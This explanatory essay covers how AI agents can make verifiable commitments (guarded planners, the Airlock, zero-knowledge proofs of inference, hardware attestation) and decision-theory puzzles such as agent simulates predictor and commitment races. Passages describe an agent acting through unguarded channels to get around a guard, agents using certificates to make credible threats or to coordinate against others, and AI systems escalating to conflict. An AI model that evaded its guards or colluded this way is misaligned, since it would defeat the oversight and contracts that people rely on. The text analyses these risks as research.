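The guard's certificate covers one simple rule for all future games, while the Airlock requires a new proof for each action. With the Airlock, the agent can follow a strategy of any complexity, as long as it can supply each proof. The family and the agency also avoid the circularity problem. The fee is already in the Airlock when the agent starts work, so neither side has to wait for the other's certificate before making its promise.

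Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the Airlock enforces the contract against any agent, even a malicious one, if certain assumptions hold, such as the accuracy of the tool models. They did not measure how long agents take to find the proofs, so it is unclear how well the system would work in practice. *PCM* (2026) describes a narrower check for agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. Before an agent signs a transaction, an automatic solver tests whether the transaction complies with a policy at every price that might apply.

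### Proving which model ran

Other certificates identify the agent's model or code instead of proving a rule about its behavior. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the owner to one set of weights. After running the model, the owner proves that those weights produce the given output from the given input. In *NanoZK* (2026), each layer of the network has its own proof of a few kilobytes, and hashes of the values passed between layers link the proofs. The verifier checks the proofs and checks that the commitment matches the model the owner announced.

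These proofs take a long time to produce for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The 183-kilobyte proof took 2.4 seconds to check. For the version with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds per pass through the network. A model normally makes one pass for each token, or piece of a word, it writes, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days.

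*Towards Verifiable AI* also introduces a lighter method. The prover commits to all the values the network computes, which takes about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is much larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and gives weaker assurance because it covers only part of the computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but its proofs concern how the owner trained the model, not what the model produced.

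A zero-knowledge proof of a model's output can replace a simulation of the model. If the input was the partner's actual program, and something forces the agent to act on the output, the partner learns the agent's move without running the model or seeing its weights. But the proof covers only that input, so it can't establish a general rule such as "cooperates with every certified partner". If two models each wait for a proof of the other's output before choosing, both will wait forever. A proof that only identifies the model is weaker still, because that model may defect.

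Hardware attestation establishes which program a machine is running. The processor hashes the code it has loaded into protected memory and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. A partner that trusts the manufacturer can compare this hash with that of a program it knows. Ciliberto and colleagues use attestation so that both sides can confirm that the Airlock is genuine, whoever owns the computer. Attestation doesn't require a proof about the program's behavior, but a program that defects can pass it as easily as one that cooperates.

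In some systems, "proof" means a record of what people and programs did. The certificates in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) include receipts for decisions, human approvals and the information needed to replay an action. They can help an investigator find out who approved the action, but they don't prove what its effects will be.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the partner still needs to know |
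|---|---|---|
| Proof about a guard | The guard follows its rule whatever the planner proposes | Whether this code is running |
| Zero-knowledge proof of an output | The committed model gave this output for this input | What it does with other inputs, and whether the agent acts on the output |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The owner trained the model in the stated way | How the model behaves |
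| Hardware attestation | This program is running on this machine | What the program will do |
| Receipts and approvals | Who approved or recorded an action | Whether the action keeps the agent's promise |

Attestation and a proof about a guard complement each other, since attestation shows that the guard is running and the proof shows what it will do.

### Proofs that AI writes

Necula and Lee thought that the difficulty of generating proofs automatically was one of the most serious obstacles to wide use of their method. Their own prover, which they called a toy, sometimes could not continue until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. Necula thought it unlikely that this approach would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would produce the proofs as they translated the code.

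Language models have since made proofs much easier to write. Duclaux and colleagues produced their 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models wrote most of them. The researchers designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure. They didn't need to trust the agents' work, because Lean checked every proof. Anyone relying on a theorem still has to read its statement and the project's ten basic definitions, and trust Lean and the logic library the project uses.

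Duclaux and colleagues also proved a conjecture by Critch and colleagues that when the proof-searching cooperator plays CupodBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The proof is by symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. The proof-searching cooperator never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot gets 0 points even though it cooperates, because its opponent finds no proof that it will.

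AI has helped verify practical software too. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a 2026 project by Paraskevopoulou that used a language model to develop a substantial proof that a compiler translates programs correctly. They also describe a proposal to translate financial policies into Lean and check an agent's actions against them before the actions run. A compiler is far more complicated than a guard, so AI can probably write proofs about guards easily.

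If writing proofs takes less computation, that also helps partners that search for proofs on their own. But they would have to run a new search for each new opponent.

### What a certificate can miss

A valid proof offers no protection if it proves the wrong property. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent could comply with every clause and still arrange an impossible trip. They suggest using other AI agents to draft contracts, explain the clauses in plain language and look for unwanted outcomes that the contract allows. The guarded planner has the same weakness. If cooperating means shipping goods, a guard that only checks whether the agent sent a parcel would let it ship an empty box.

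An owner could also send a certificate for one program and then deploy another. Attestation can expose this if the hash covers the guard and everything that could change it. The Airlock also relies on its models of the outside world. If a payment service charges a fee that the model leaves out, an agent could have a valid proof that it is within its budget and still overspend.

A guard that controls one move can't stop the planner from acting through any other channels it has, such as sending an email or using another account. The Airlock closes these channels by isolating the agent, but isolation may not keep information private. If the agent's model runs on an outside company's servers, that company receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

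Proofs about the planner itself would close some of these gaps, but they are hard to produce for large neural networks. In one common type of network, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input. A network with only 100 such units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and large models have millions of units. Cooperation is also hard to define exactly when a model's inputs and outputs are ordinary language. A guard avoids the first problem because its proof doesn't depend on the planner's behavior, but someone still has to state its rule exactly.

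Certificates can make threats credible as well as promises. In a bargaining game, an agent could prove that its guard will accept only the larger share, which would make the agent a more effective bully. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that binding commitments can also help agents coordinate in ways that harm others, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts.

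## How can greater computing power leave an agent worse off?

An agent with little computing power can sometimes predict a much stronger one from a few facts about how it makes decisions. This can hurt the stronger agent if it always works out its opponent's move and then makes the best reply, because the opponent can choose its move with that reply in mind. The best-known example is a variation on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes.

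### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (Bostrom, 2001) gives the usual amounts. Box A contains $1,000, and box B contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice, and put the million in box B only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

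| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Take only box B** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Some argue for taking both boxes because the contents are already fixed, and the two together always hold $1,000 more than box B alone. Others argue for taking only box B because players who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. Wolpert and Benford (2010) show in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the two recommendations assume different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the choice and the prediction depend on each other.

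Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, considers only what an action causes, so it recommends taking both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) criticize it in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* for doing badly in such problems. They prefer updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy for all situations in advance, and assumes that every copy or simulation of its reasoning will reach the same decision. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent takes only box B, because the simulation will do the same and the box will be full.

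### Agent simulates predictor

In 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of the problem, called agent simulates predictor, in which updateless decision theory also does badly. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's entire program. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail and relies on a high-level description of which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power it has.

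The agent decides in four steps:

1. It runs the predictor's program and finds out whether box B contains the million.
2. If it does, both boxes are worth $1,001,000 and box B alone is worth $1,000,000.
3. If it doesn't, both boxes are worth $1,000 and box B alone is worth nothing.
4. Both boxes are worth $1,000 more in either case, so the agent takes both.

The predictor can work this out without running the agent:

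1. The agent has enough computing power to find out the prediction, and will do so.
2. Whatever the prediction is, the agent will then value both boxes at $1,000 more than box B alone.
3. The agent will therefore take both boxes, so box B should be empty.

When the agent runs the predictor, it finds that box B is empty and leaves with $1,000. The prediction was correct, and the agent made no arithmetic errors. A weaker agent that couldn't run the predictor would get $1,000,000, as long as the predictor could tell that it would take only box B.

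Updateless decision theory fails here because the agent ignores its observations but still relies on its calculations. When the predictor simulates the agent, the agent can't know the prediction before deciding. In Drescher's version, the agent can calculate the prediction first, and it treats the result as a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. It therefore gives that prediction a probability of 1, even when it considers taking only one box.

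The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a proof-searching cooperator as the predictor. Suppose its opponent is an agent of Drescher's kind, with enough computing power to run the whole proof search. The agent computes the other program's move and defects, because defecting scores more whatever that move is. Since the agent defects, the proof-searching cooperator can't find a proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects as well. Each gets 1 point, while a second proof-searching cooperator in the agent's place would have got 3.

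The strong agent is legible in these examples because a short argument can establish what it will do. But legibility doesn't help an agent whose behavior gives others no reason to cooperate, just as clarity doesn't help a strategy that always cooperates.

### A version with proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved that two proof-searching programs without a length limit cooperate, gave a formal version of Drescher's problem in 2011. The agent searches all proofs up to length *M* and takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, up to a much shorter length, *N*, but has the extra axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent.

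Let *X* be the amount in box B. The predictor can reason as follows without knowing *X*:

1. The agent can run the predictor, and a record of that run proves what *X* is. So the agent proves that taking only box B leads to *X* and that taking both leads to *X* + $1,000.
2. Suppose the agent takes only box B anyway. It must then have found another proof, that taking only box B leads to more than *X* + $1,000.
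3. Taking only box B can't lead to two different amounts, so the agent's system can prove that the agent doesn't take only box B.
4. But by assumption the agent does take only box B, and a record of its own run would prove that too. Its proof system would then contain a contradiction, which the predictor's extra axiom rules out.
5. The agent therefore takes both boxes.

This argument can fit within *N* even though the agent's computation is far too long for the predictor to follow. The predictor leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

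The agent can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. That system includes the axiom that the agent's own system is consistent, so such a proof would also show that the agent's system is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. This affects what the agent concludes about the action it doesn't take. Once it has calculated that box B is empty, taking only that box would mean that the predictor had proved something false. The agent can't rule this out, as it could if it trusted the predictor, so it concludes that taking only box B would get it nothing.

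An agent with such doubts is arguably right to take both boxes. The result is still troubling, because the agent proves that taking only box B leads to $0 and never proves that it leads to $1,000,000.

The outcome changes if the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power. Suppose the predictor can search every proof in Peano Arithmetic, which no real computer could do. The agent can search only proofs within a length limit, but it uses the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound.

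1. The agent's computation is finite, so Peano Arithmetic can prove which action it takes, and the predictor finds that proof.
2. The agent can show in a short proof that the prediction will match its action, because it knows that Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements.
3. It therefore proves that taking only box B leads to $1,000,000. It can't prove that either action leads to more, so it takes only box B.

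*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* calls this case "agent-trusts-predictor". The agent gets a thousand times as much as in Slepnev's version, even though it now has less computing power than the predictor instead of more. The axioms have also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of computing power.

Some critics doubt that the problem is a fair test, because the predictor responds to how the agent reasons. Proposed remedies are meant to make the agent ignore the prediction or avoid calculating it.

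### Two numbers that add up to ten

Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler game in which a person exploits a powerful agent. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the person completely.

| The person writes | The agent's best reply | The person gets | The agent gets |
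|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $3 |
| 9 | 1 | $9 | $1 |
| 10 | Any number | $10 or nothing | $0 |

The person doesn't know how the agent works, but has heard that it predicts people very well. So the person writes 9, confident that the agent will foresee this and write 1. Writing 10 would be riskier, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to choose 0.

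Two equally powerful agents could presumably agree on $5 each, so the agent does worse against a much weaker opponent than it might against an equal. But the person would do badly if the agent didn't behave as expected. For example, a demand for 9 earns nothing against an agent that always writes 5.

### Schelling and Brams

Economists knew weakness could be an advantage long before anyone applied the idea to programs. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by being unable to respond. A threat has no effect on someone who can't receive it, and someone who makes a final demand and then cuts off communication leaves the other side to accept it or lose the deal. In the game with two numbers, the person has this advantage without trying, because the person can't predict the agent and so only the agent can adjust.

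In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the political scientist Steven Brams wrote about a player who knows the other's choice in advance. According to the summary of his paradox in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023), this knowledge puts the player at a disadvantage in certain games.

The game of Chicken is the standard example. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, two drivers who both give way get 3 points each. Suppose one driver is omniscient and the other knows it. The ordinary driver decides to keep going. The omniscient driver foresees this and gives way, because it gets 1.5 points for giving way and only 1 for crashing. The ordinary driver gets 3.5.

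If neither driver could predict the other, one equilibrium would have each driver giving way half the time and averaging 2.25 points. When one driver is omniscient, that driver scores 0.75 points less than this average, and the other scores 1.25 points more.

### A bounded player against an unbounded one

In Chicken and the game with two numbers, the stronger player predicts a single move. *Bounded versus unbounded rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) shows a similar effect in repeated games, where the stronger player can learn its opponent's whole strategy.

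In the model, two players play the same game repeatedly. The bounded player must use a connected finite automaton, while the unbounded player can use any strategy. An automaton is connected if its opponent can move it from any state to any other through some series of moves. Tit-for-tat is connected because an opponent can make it defect by defecting and make it cooperate again by cooperating. Grim is not connected because once it starts defecting, the opponent can't make it cooperate again.

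Write U(*s*, *A*) for the average payoff per round that the unbounded player gets in the long run by using strategy *s* against automaton *A*. The theorem states that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy. In other words, there is a strategy *s*\* such that

U(*s*\*, *A*) ≥ U(*s*, *A*) for every strategy *s* and every connected automaton *A*.

Such a strategy can alternate between testing the automaton and exploiting the results. The first round of tests is designed for an automaton with one state, the next for one with at most two, and so on. After each round, the player repeats the most profitable sequence of moves it has found, for much longer than the tests took. Eventually the tests allow for enough states to identify the automaton correctly. Testing doesn't reduce the player's long-run average payoff, because the tests take up a shrinking share of the game and a connected automaton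 never punishes a test forever.

The unbounded player has no dominant strategy if the bounded player can also use automata that aren't connected. With Axelrod's payoffs, the best reply to an automaton that always cooperates is to defect every round, which earns 5 points a round, while the best reply to Grim is never to defect, which earns 3. The unbounded player can't tell the two automata apart without defecting, and a single defection against Grim lowers its average to 1.

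The unbounded player's dominant strategy makes it predictable, although having such a strategy is normally an advantage. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* concludes that the weaker player can sometimes use this predictability to "blackmail" the stronger one. The bounded player knows that its opponent will find the best reply to whatever automaton it chooses, so it chooses the automaton whose best reply leaves the bounded player best off.

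In one example from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a seven-state automaton alternates between defecting and cooperating as long as the opponent cooperates. If the opponent defects during this alternation, the automaton defects for the next five rounds and then starts again. It is connected because it always returns to its starting state.

| Unbounded player's behavior | Its average | The automaton's average |
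|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Defect only when the automaton cooperates, and during the punishment | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Always defect | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The unbounded player does best to cooperate in every round, even though the automaton defects in half of them. Automata with longer cycles and longer punishments could push the unbounded player's average down almost to 1 point and average nearly 4.33 themselves. They can't push it below 1 point, which the unbounded player can always get by defecting.

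If the unbounded player were committed to tit-for-tat, it and this automaton would end up defecting forever, and the automaton would average 1 point. A bounded player who expected tit-for-tat would therefore choose an automaton that cooperates, and both players would get 3. So the dominant strategy earns half as much as tit-for-tat would, even though it does at least as well as tit-for-tat against every automaton. This is possible because dominance compares strategies against the same automaton, while the bounded player chooses a different automaton depending on which strategy it expects.

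### What does the harm

In Chicken, we can separate the effect of being able to predict the other driver's move from the effect of being known to have that ability. Suppose the other driver gives way half the time when it thinks its opponent is ordinary, but never gives way when it expects the agent to predict its move and make the best reply.

| Can the agent predict the other driver? | Does the other driver think so? | Agent's average | Other driver's average |
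|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Yes | No | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Yes | Yes | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| No | Yes | 1.25 | 2.25 |

(In the rows where the agent can't predict, it gives way half the time.)

An agent that can predict the other driver's move gains a quarter of a point if the ability is secret, because it never crashes and never gives way unnecessarily. It ends up worse off when the other driver knows about the ability and expects the agent to act on it. An agent that is only believed to have this ability does even worse, because it can't see that the other driver has stopped giving way.

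An agent can suffer the same kind of loss without any advantage in computing power. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who can use a wealthy stock-trading program's source code to predict its behavior. The researcher has written a virus that will cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each unless the program pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if fairly sure that the program will pay.

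If the program follows causal decision theory, it pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the researcher expected a refusal, the program would never receive the demand. The program doesn't have to simulate anyone to lose money this way, because a message tells it that the virus is out.

Computing power adds to this problem by letting an agent respond to moves it hasn't seen. In the game with two numbers, the players write at the same time, so a person facing an ordinary opponent couldn't safely demand 9. But if the agent can simulate the person, the effect is the same as if the person moved first and showed the agent the number. An agent that could simulate the person but had a firm reputation for writing 5 would be no worse off for having that ability.

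### Games where more power does no harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a player isn't hurt by being known to make the best reply. That reply is the worst one for the opponent, so the opponent can't profit by inducing it. Gilboa and Samet proved that in a repeated zero-sum game, the unbounded player can push an automaton's long-run average payoff down to its security level, which is the most the automaton's owner could guarantee by choosing a move that the opponent sees before replying. The result holds for every finite automaton, connected or not.

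In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The unbounded player can go through a list of all finite automata and predict each move using the first one that fits the play so far. Each wrong prediction rules out at least one automaton, and the opponent's automaton is on the list, so the wrong predictions eventually stop. From then on, the unbounded player wins every round. It doesn't need to run tests, so it doesn't matter whether the opponent's automaton is connected. A player who chose at random would break even on average, but these automata can't use chance.

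Predictive power is also harmless when the players want the same outcome, because the other player will choose the move whose best reply is best for both. It can even prevent mistakes, because an omniscient player can't fall into the paradox of altruism that *Game theory and omniscience* discusses. In this paradox, players who each try to get the best outcome for the others leave everyone worse off, as when two people each wait for the other to go through a door first.

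When interests partly conflict, whether greater computing power helps or hurts an agent depends on what the agent would have received without it. In the earlier trading example, the buyer knows that the seller will predict and match its choice, so it picks the standard it prefers, A. The seller then gets 1 point, which is less than the 2 it would get under standard B but more than the 0.67 it would average if both chose at random.

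| Game | Payoff if neither player can predict the other | Payoff to a player known to predict and make the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 1 |
| Choosing a standard, as the seller | 0.67 | 1 |
| One-round Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Two numbers that add up to ten | 5, if they split the money equally | 1 |

In the ordinary one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect anyway, so predictive power changes nothing. It hurts an agent in a program game, where a conditional cooperator would have cooperated if it could have proved that the agent would do the same.

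## Can the stronger agent recover by becoming predictable?

In Drescher's problem and the game with two numbers, the strong agent loses because its opponent expects it to make the best reply to whatever it calculates. The obvious remedy is for the agent to choose a rule before it calculates and keep to it afterward. It then has to decide how much to think before choosing the rule, and the other player needs some way to find out which rule it chose.

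### Choosing a rule early

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gives an algorithm for this. It uses a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted. The inductor works like a prediction market in which simple programs bet on statements, and its probabilities improve the longer it runs. Suppose the agent has time to run the inductor for *n* stages. It first stops at a much earlier stage, f(*n*), which might be the thousandth of a million, and then proceeds as follows:

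1. Using the beliefs it has at stage f(*n*), it estimates the payoff of each rule on a list. A rule is a program that takes the inductor's later beliefs as input and returns an action.
2. It chooses the rule with the highest estimate.
3. It runs the inductor up to stage *n* and takes whatever action the rule returns.

The agent chooses the rule π that maximizes E[U | the agent uses π], where U is its payoff and E is the average according to its beliefs at stage f(*n*). It then takes the action π(Pₙ), where Pₙ is its beliefs at stage *n*. Occasionally it picks a rule at random, to gather evidence about rules it would otherwise never try. The list of rules grows slowly with *n*, because if it grew quickly, the rule with the highest estimate would tend to be one the agent had overrated based on its early beliefs.

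Suppose the predictor in Drescher's problem can run the inductor for more than f(*n*) stages but far fewer than *n*. It can then repeat the agent's first stage and see which rule the agent chose. When it chooses, the agent can't yet calculate the prediction, but it expects the prediction to match its rule. The agent values "take only box B" at about $1,000,000 and "take both boxes" at about $1,000, so it chooses to take only box B. Later it calculates that box B is full, and still takes only that box.

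The best rule depends on how the predictor responds. If the predictor fills box B whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box, Demski's agent takes only box B just over 95% of the time. It takes both boxes the rest of the time, which gains it about $50 on average. If the amount in box B is proportional to the predictor's confidence, the agent always takes only box B.

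In the game with two numbers, the agent could choose the rule "write 5". A person who knows this does best to write 5 too, so the agent gets $5 instead of $1. But the agent would earn even more with the rule "write 9", because a person who knows that rule does best to write 1. So by choosing a rule early, an agent that would have been exploited can exploit the person instead.

### When the other player doesn't know the rule

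A rule helps the agent only if the other player finds out about it. In the last column below, the other player wrongly expects the agent to make the best reply, so the predictor leaves box B empty and the person writes 9.

| Game | Agent's rule | Payoff if the other player knows the rule | Payoff if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drescher's problem | Make the best reply | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Drescher's problem | Always take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
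| Drescher's problem | Take only box B if it is full, otherwise both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Two numbers | Make the best reply | $1 | $1 |
| Two numbers | Always write 5 | $5 | $0 |
| Two numbers | Write 5, but give in to a higher demand half the time | $5 | $0.50 |

An agent that always takes only box B risks $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000, so the rule is worth adopting if the predictor is more than 0.1% likely to recognize it. Always writing 5 beats the best reply only if the person is more than 20% likely to recognize the rule. Giving in to a demand for 9 half the time lowers that threshold to about 11%. This still deters a person who knows the rule, because demanding 9 would earn them $4.50 on average, less than the $5 they would get from an even split.

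The third rule in the table uses the agent's computing power to limit its losses. Suppose the predictor fills box B if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. If we ignore limits on proof length, it finds one, for the same reason that the proof-searching cooperator cooperates with a simulation program that copies its move. A predictor that used another method might expect the agent to take both boxes. That prediction would also be correct, because the agent takes both when box B is empty.

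The weaker player has to establish what the rule is and that the agent can't override it. A guard with a certificate could prove both. Without a certificate, the weaker player would have to repeat the agent's first stage, so an agent that meets partners of different strengths would have to keep that stage short enough for the weakest to repeat.

### Other ways to become predictable

Wei Dai had earlier proposed UDT2, an extension of updateless decision theory in which the agent also chooses a program for making its decision before it has thought for long. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019), an agent using UDT2 decides how long to think before choosing the program, whereas policy selection sets a fixed limit.

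An agent could also answer quickly. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program for *N* steps and, if it hasn't finished, assumes the agent will take both boxes. The agent could try proofs in order of length, keep track of its running time, and stop as soon as it proves that taking only box B now leads to $1,000,000. But the proof has to describe the predictor, including *N*. If *N* has no description shorter than its own digits, describing it takes about log₂ *N* bits, and there are about *N* texts of that length. By the time the agent has tried them all, the predictor has stopped running its program. The method can work if *N* is enormous but easy to describe, like a tower of exponents.

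An agent that learned by trial and error would learn the wrong strategy. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers a learner that occasionally tries an action at random, facing a predictor that can't foresee these trials. The prediction is the same whichever action the learner tries, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, and the learner ends up taking both.

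Asymptotic decision theory avoids this by evaluating whole strategies. In the version described by Diffractor (2018), in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the agent has a list of models, each of which specifies what would happen to any agent placed in the problem. In each round, the agent does three things:

1. It rejects any model that has mispredicted the agent's own payoffs.
2. For each remaining model, it estimates the highest payoff that any strategy on a second list would earn.
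3. It picks the model that promises the most and follows the best strategy for that model.

In the correct model of Drescher's problem, the strategy "always take only box B" earns $1,000,000, so an agent that uses this model learns to follow that strategy. In the two-number game, a model in which the person adapts to the agent's strategy would lead the agent to write 9. If the person kept writing 9 regardless, the agent would get nothing until it rejected that model and went back to writing 1.

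The agent's list of models has to be finite because the agent always picks the most optimistic model it hasn't ruled out. With an infinite list, there could always be another model in which a button that has given a shock every time so far gives a reward on the next press. The method also treats each decision separately, so it can't plan a sequence of actions. Researchers set it aside for a while because they thought it would crash into a copy of itself in Chicken. Diffractor found an error in that argument but couldn't prove that the method generally performs well.

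A simpler remedy is to delegate the decision to a small program that always takes only box B or always writes 5. If the other player inspects this delegate before moving, the agent can think for as long as it likes before choosing the delegate. Even causal decision theory then recommends a delegate that takes only box B, because the choice of delegate affects the prediction. But if the predictor has already based its prediction on a description of the original agent, the delegate comes too late, unless the predictor could foresee that the agent would create it.

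*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a case in which the predictor can read the agent's policy. One box holds $1, and the second holds $10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the second box. If the agent takes only the second box with probability *p* and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor expects that choice with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Taking only the second box is then the best policy whenever α is above 55%. The agent consistently chose the best policy, but the researchers had told it how the payoffs worked. Because the predictor could read the policy directly, the experiment also leaves out the main difficulty in Drescher's version, the predictor's limited computing power.

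### How much to think first

Policy selection works only if f(*n*) is in the right range, and Demski offers no general way to find that range. If the agent thinks too little, its early beliefs may bind it to a bad rule, since logical inductors come with almost no guarantees about the quality of those beliefs. If it thinks too much, it already knows the prediction when it chooses, and it becomes responsive again.

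Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the trade-off with a bet on the trillionth digit of π. If the digit is odd, another player asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the player gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. An agent that considers odd and even equally likely expects to gain $450 from a rule of paying. Once it has calculated that the digit is odd, paying loses it $100. To keep to the rule, it must be updateless about this logical fact, meaning it must act on the probabilities it had before the calculation. But knowing the digit might help it elsewhere, and it can't tell in advance which facts it will regret using.

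Some agents know too much from the start to commit to a useful rule. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant, but it prefers planting to never existing. It will choose a rule of planting only if it doesn't yet know that it exists, and it may have been able to infer its existence from its first axioms.

Soto argues that the agent cannot solve this problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to ignore, because that decision would itself depend on everything it had learned. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested an intermediate stage, in which the agent would use its earliest beliefs to decide how to use somewhat later ones, and then choose the rule based on those later beliefs. Soto replied that the first stage still has to come late enough for the agent to be sensible and early enough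 for it to be ignorant, and that no general solution exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop this family of decision theories, objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because it reacts to news as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the earlier self still has to decide which actions may depend on which facts. Agents with different early beliefs will decide this differently and may fail to coordinate.

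One compromise is to be updateless about observations but update on the results of calculations. This never discourages an agent from thinking, but it fails in Drescher's problem. Being updateless about calculations is also hard to define. An agent with ordinary probabilities can return to the probabilities it had before an observation, but Garrabrant notes that a logical inductor has no such starting point. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried a different kind of inductor, which failed because uncertainty about which logical theory is true differs from uncertainty about what a calculation will return.

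Policy selection may also fail in ways that no f(*n*) that keeps growing can fix. In a problem called Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of its random trials. Suppose there is a proof that crossing is bad. An agent that crosses anyway must be making a random trial, so the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing is bad. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, and once the agent finds it, the agent crosses only as a random trial. Demski had not checked this argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it.

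More recent work looks for commitments that an agent can safely keep or revise. Under open-minded updatelessness, an agent may revise its plan when it becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered. Soto thinks this helps agents choose better partial commitments but doesn't remove the trade-off, though he notes that others disagree. *In defense of open minded UDT* suggests Drescher's problem as a possible test case for such policies. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when several kinds of updateless agents keep their properties over time. This matters to a weaker partner, who has little reason to rely on a rule if the agent will later rewrite itself to drop it.

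### When both agents commit early

Choosing a rule early works well against an opponent that adapts to it, but two agents may both commit before either knows what the other has done. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other has to give way. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash. Who counts as first depends on what each driver has learned about the other rather than on clock time, so an agent can lose the race to commit by thinking about its opponent for too long.

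With Littman and Stone's payoffs, a driver who commits to keep going gets 3.5 points if the other hasn't committed and 1 if both have. A driver who waits gets 1.5 if the other has committed. If neither has committed, suppose each gets 2.25, the average when neither can predict the other. Committing is then better as long as the other driver's chance of committing is below 5/7. If each driver commits with probability 5/7, both commit in about 51% of games, and each averages 1.71 points, less than the 2.25 they would get if neither could commit.

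Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a good rule for many situations is harder than choosing a single good action, but the race leaves less time to choose and favors rules simple enough for others to predict. Good intentions don't prevent the problem. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who makes unfair demands, but use slightly different definitions of fairness. When they meet, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up at war.

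Some people reply that highly capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes them to commit before they have thought it through. Soto adds that greater intelligence may not help, because it makes both sides better at outmaneuvering each other as well as at coordinating. He compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an agent can resist such pressure by not simulating the other until it has committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the narrower claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

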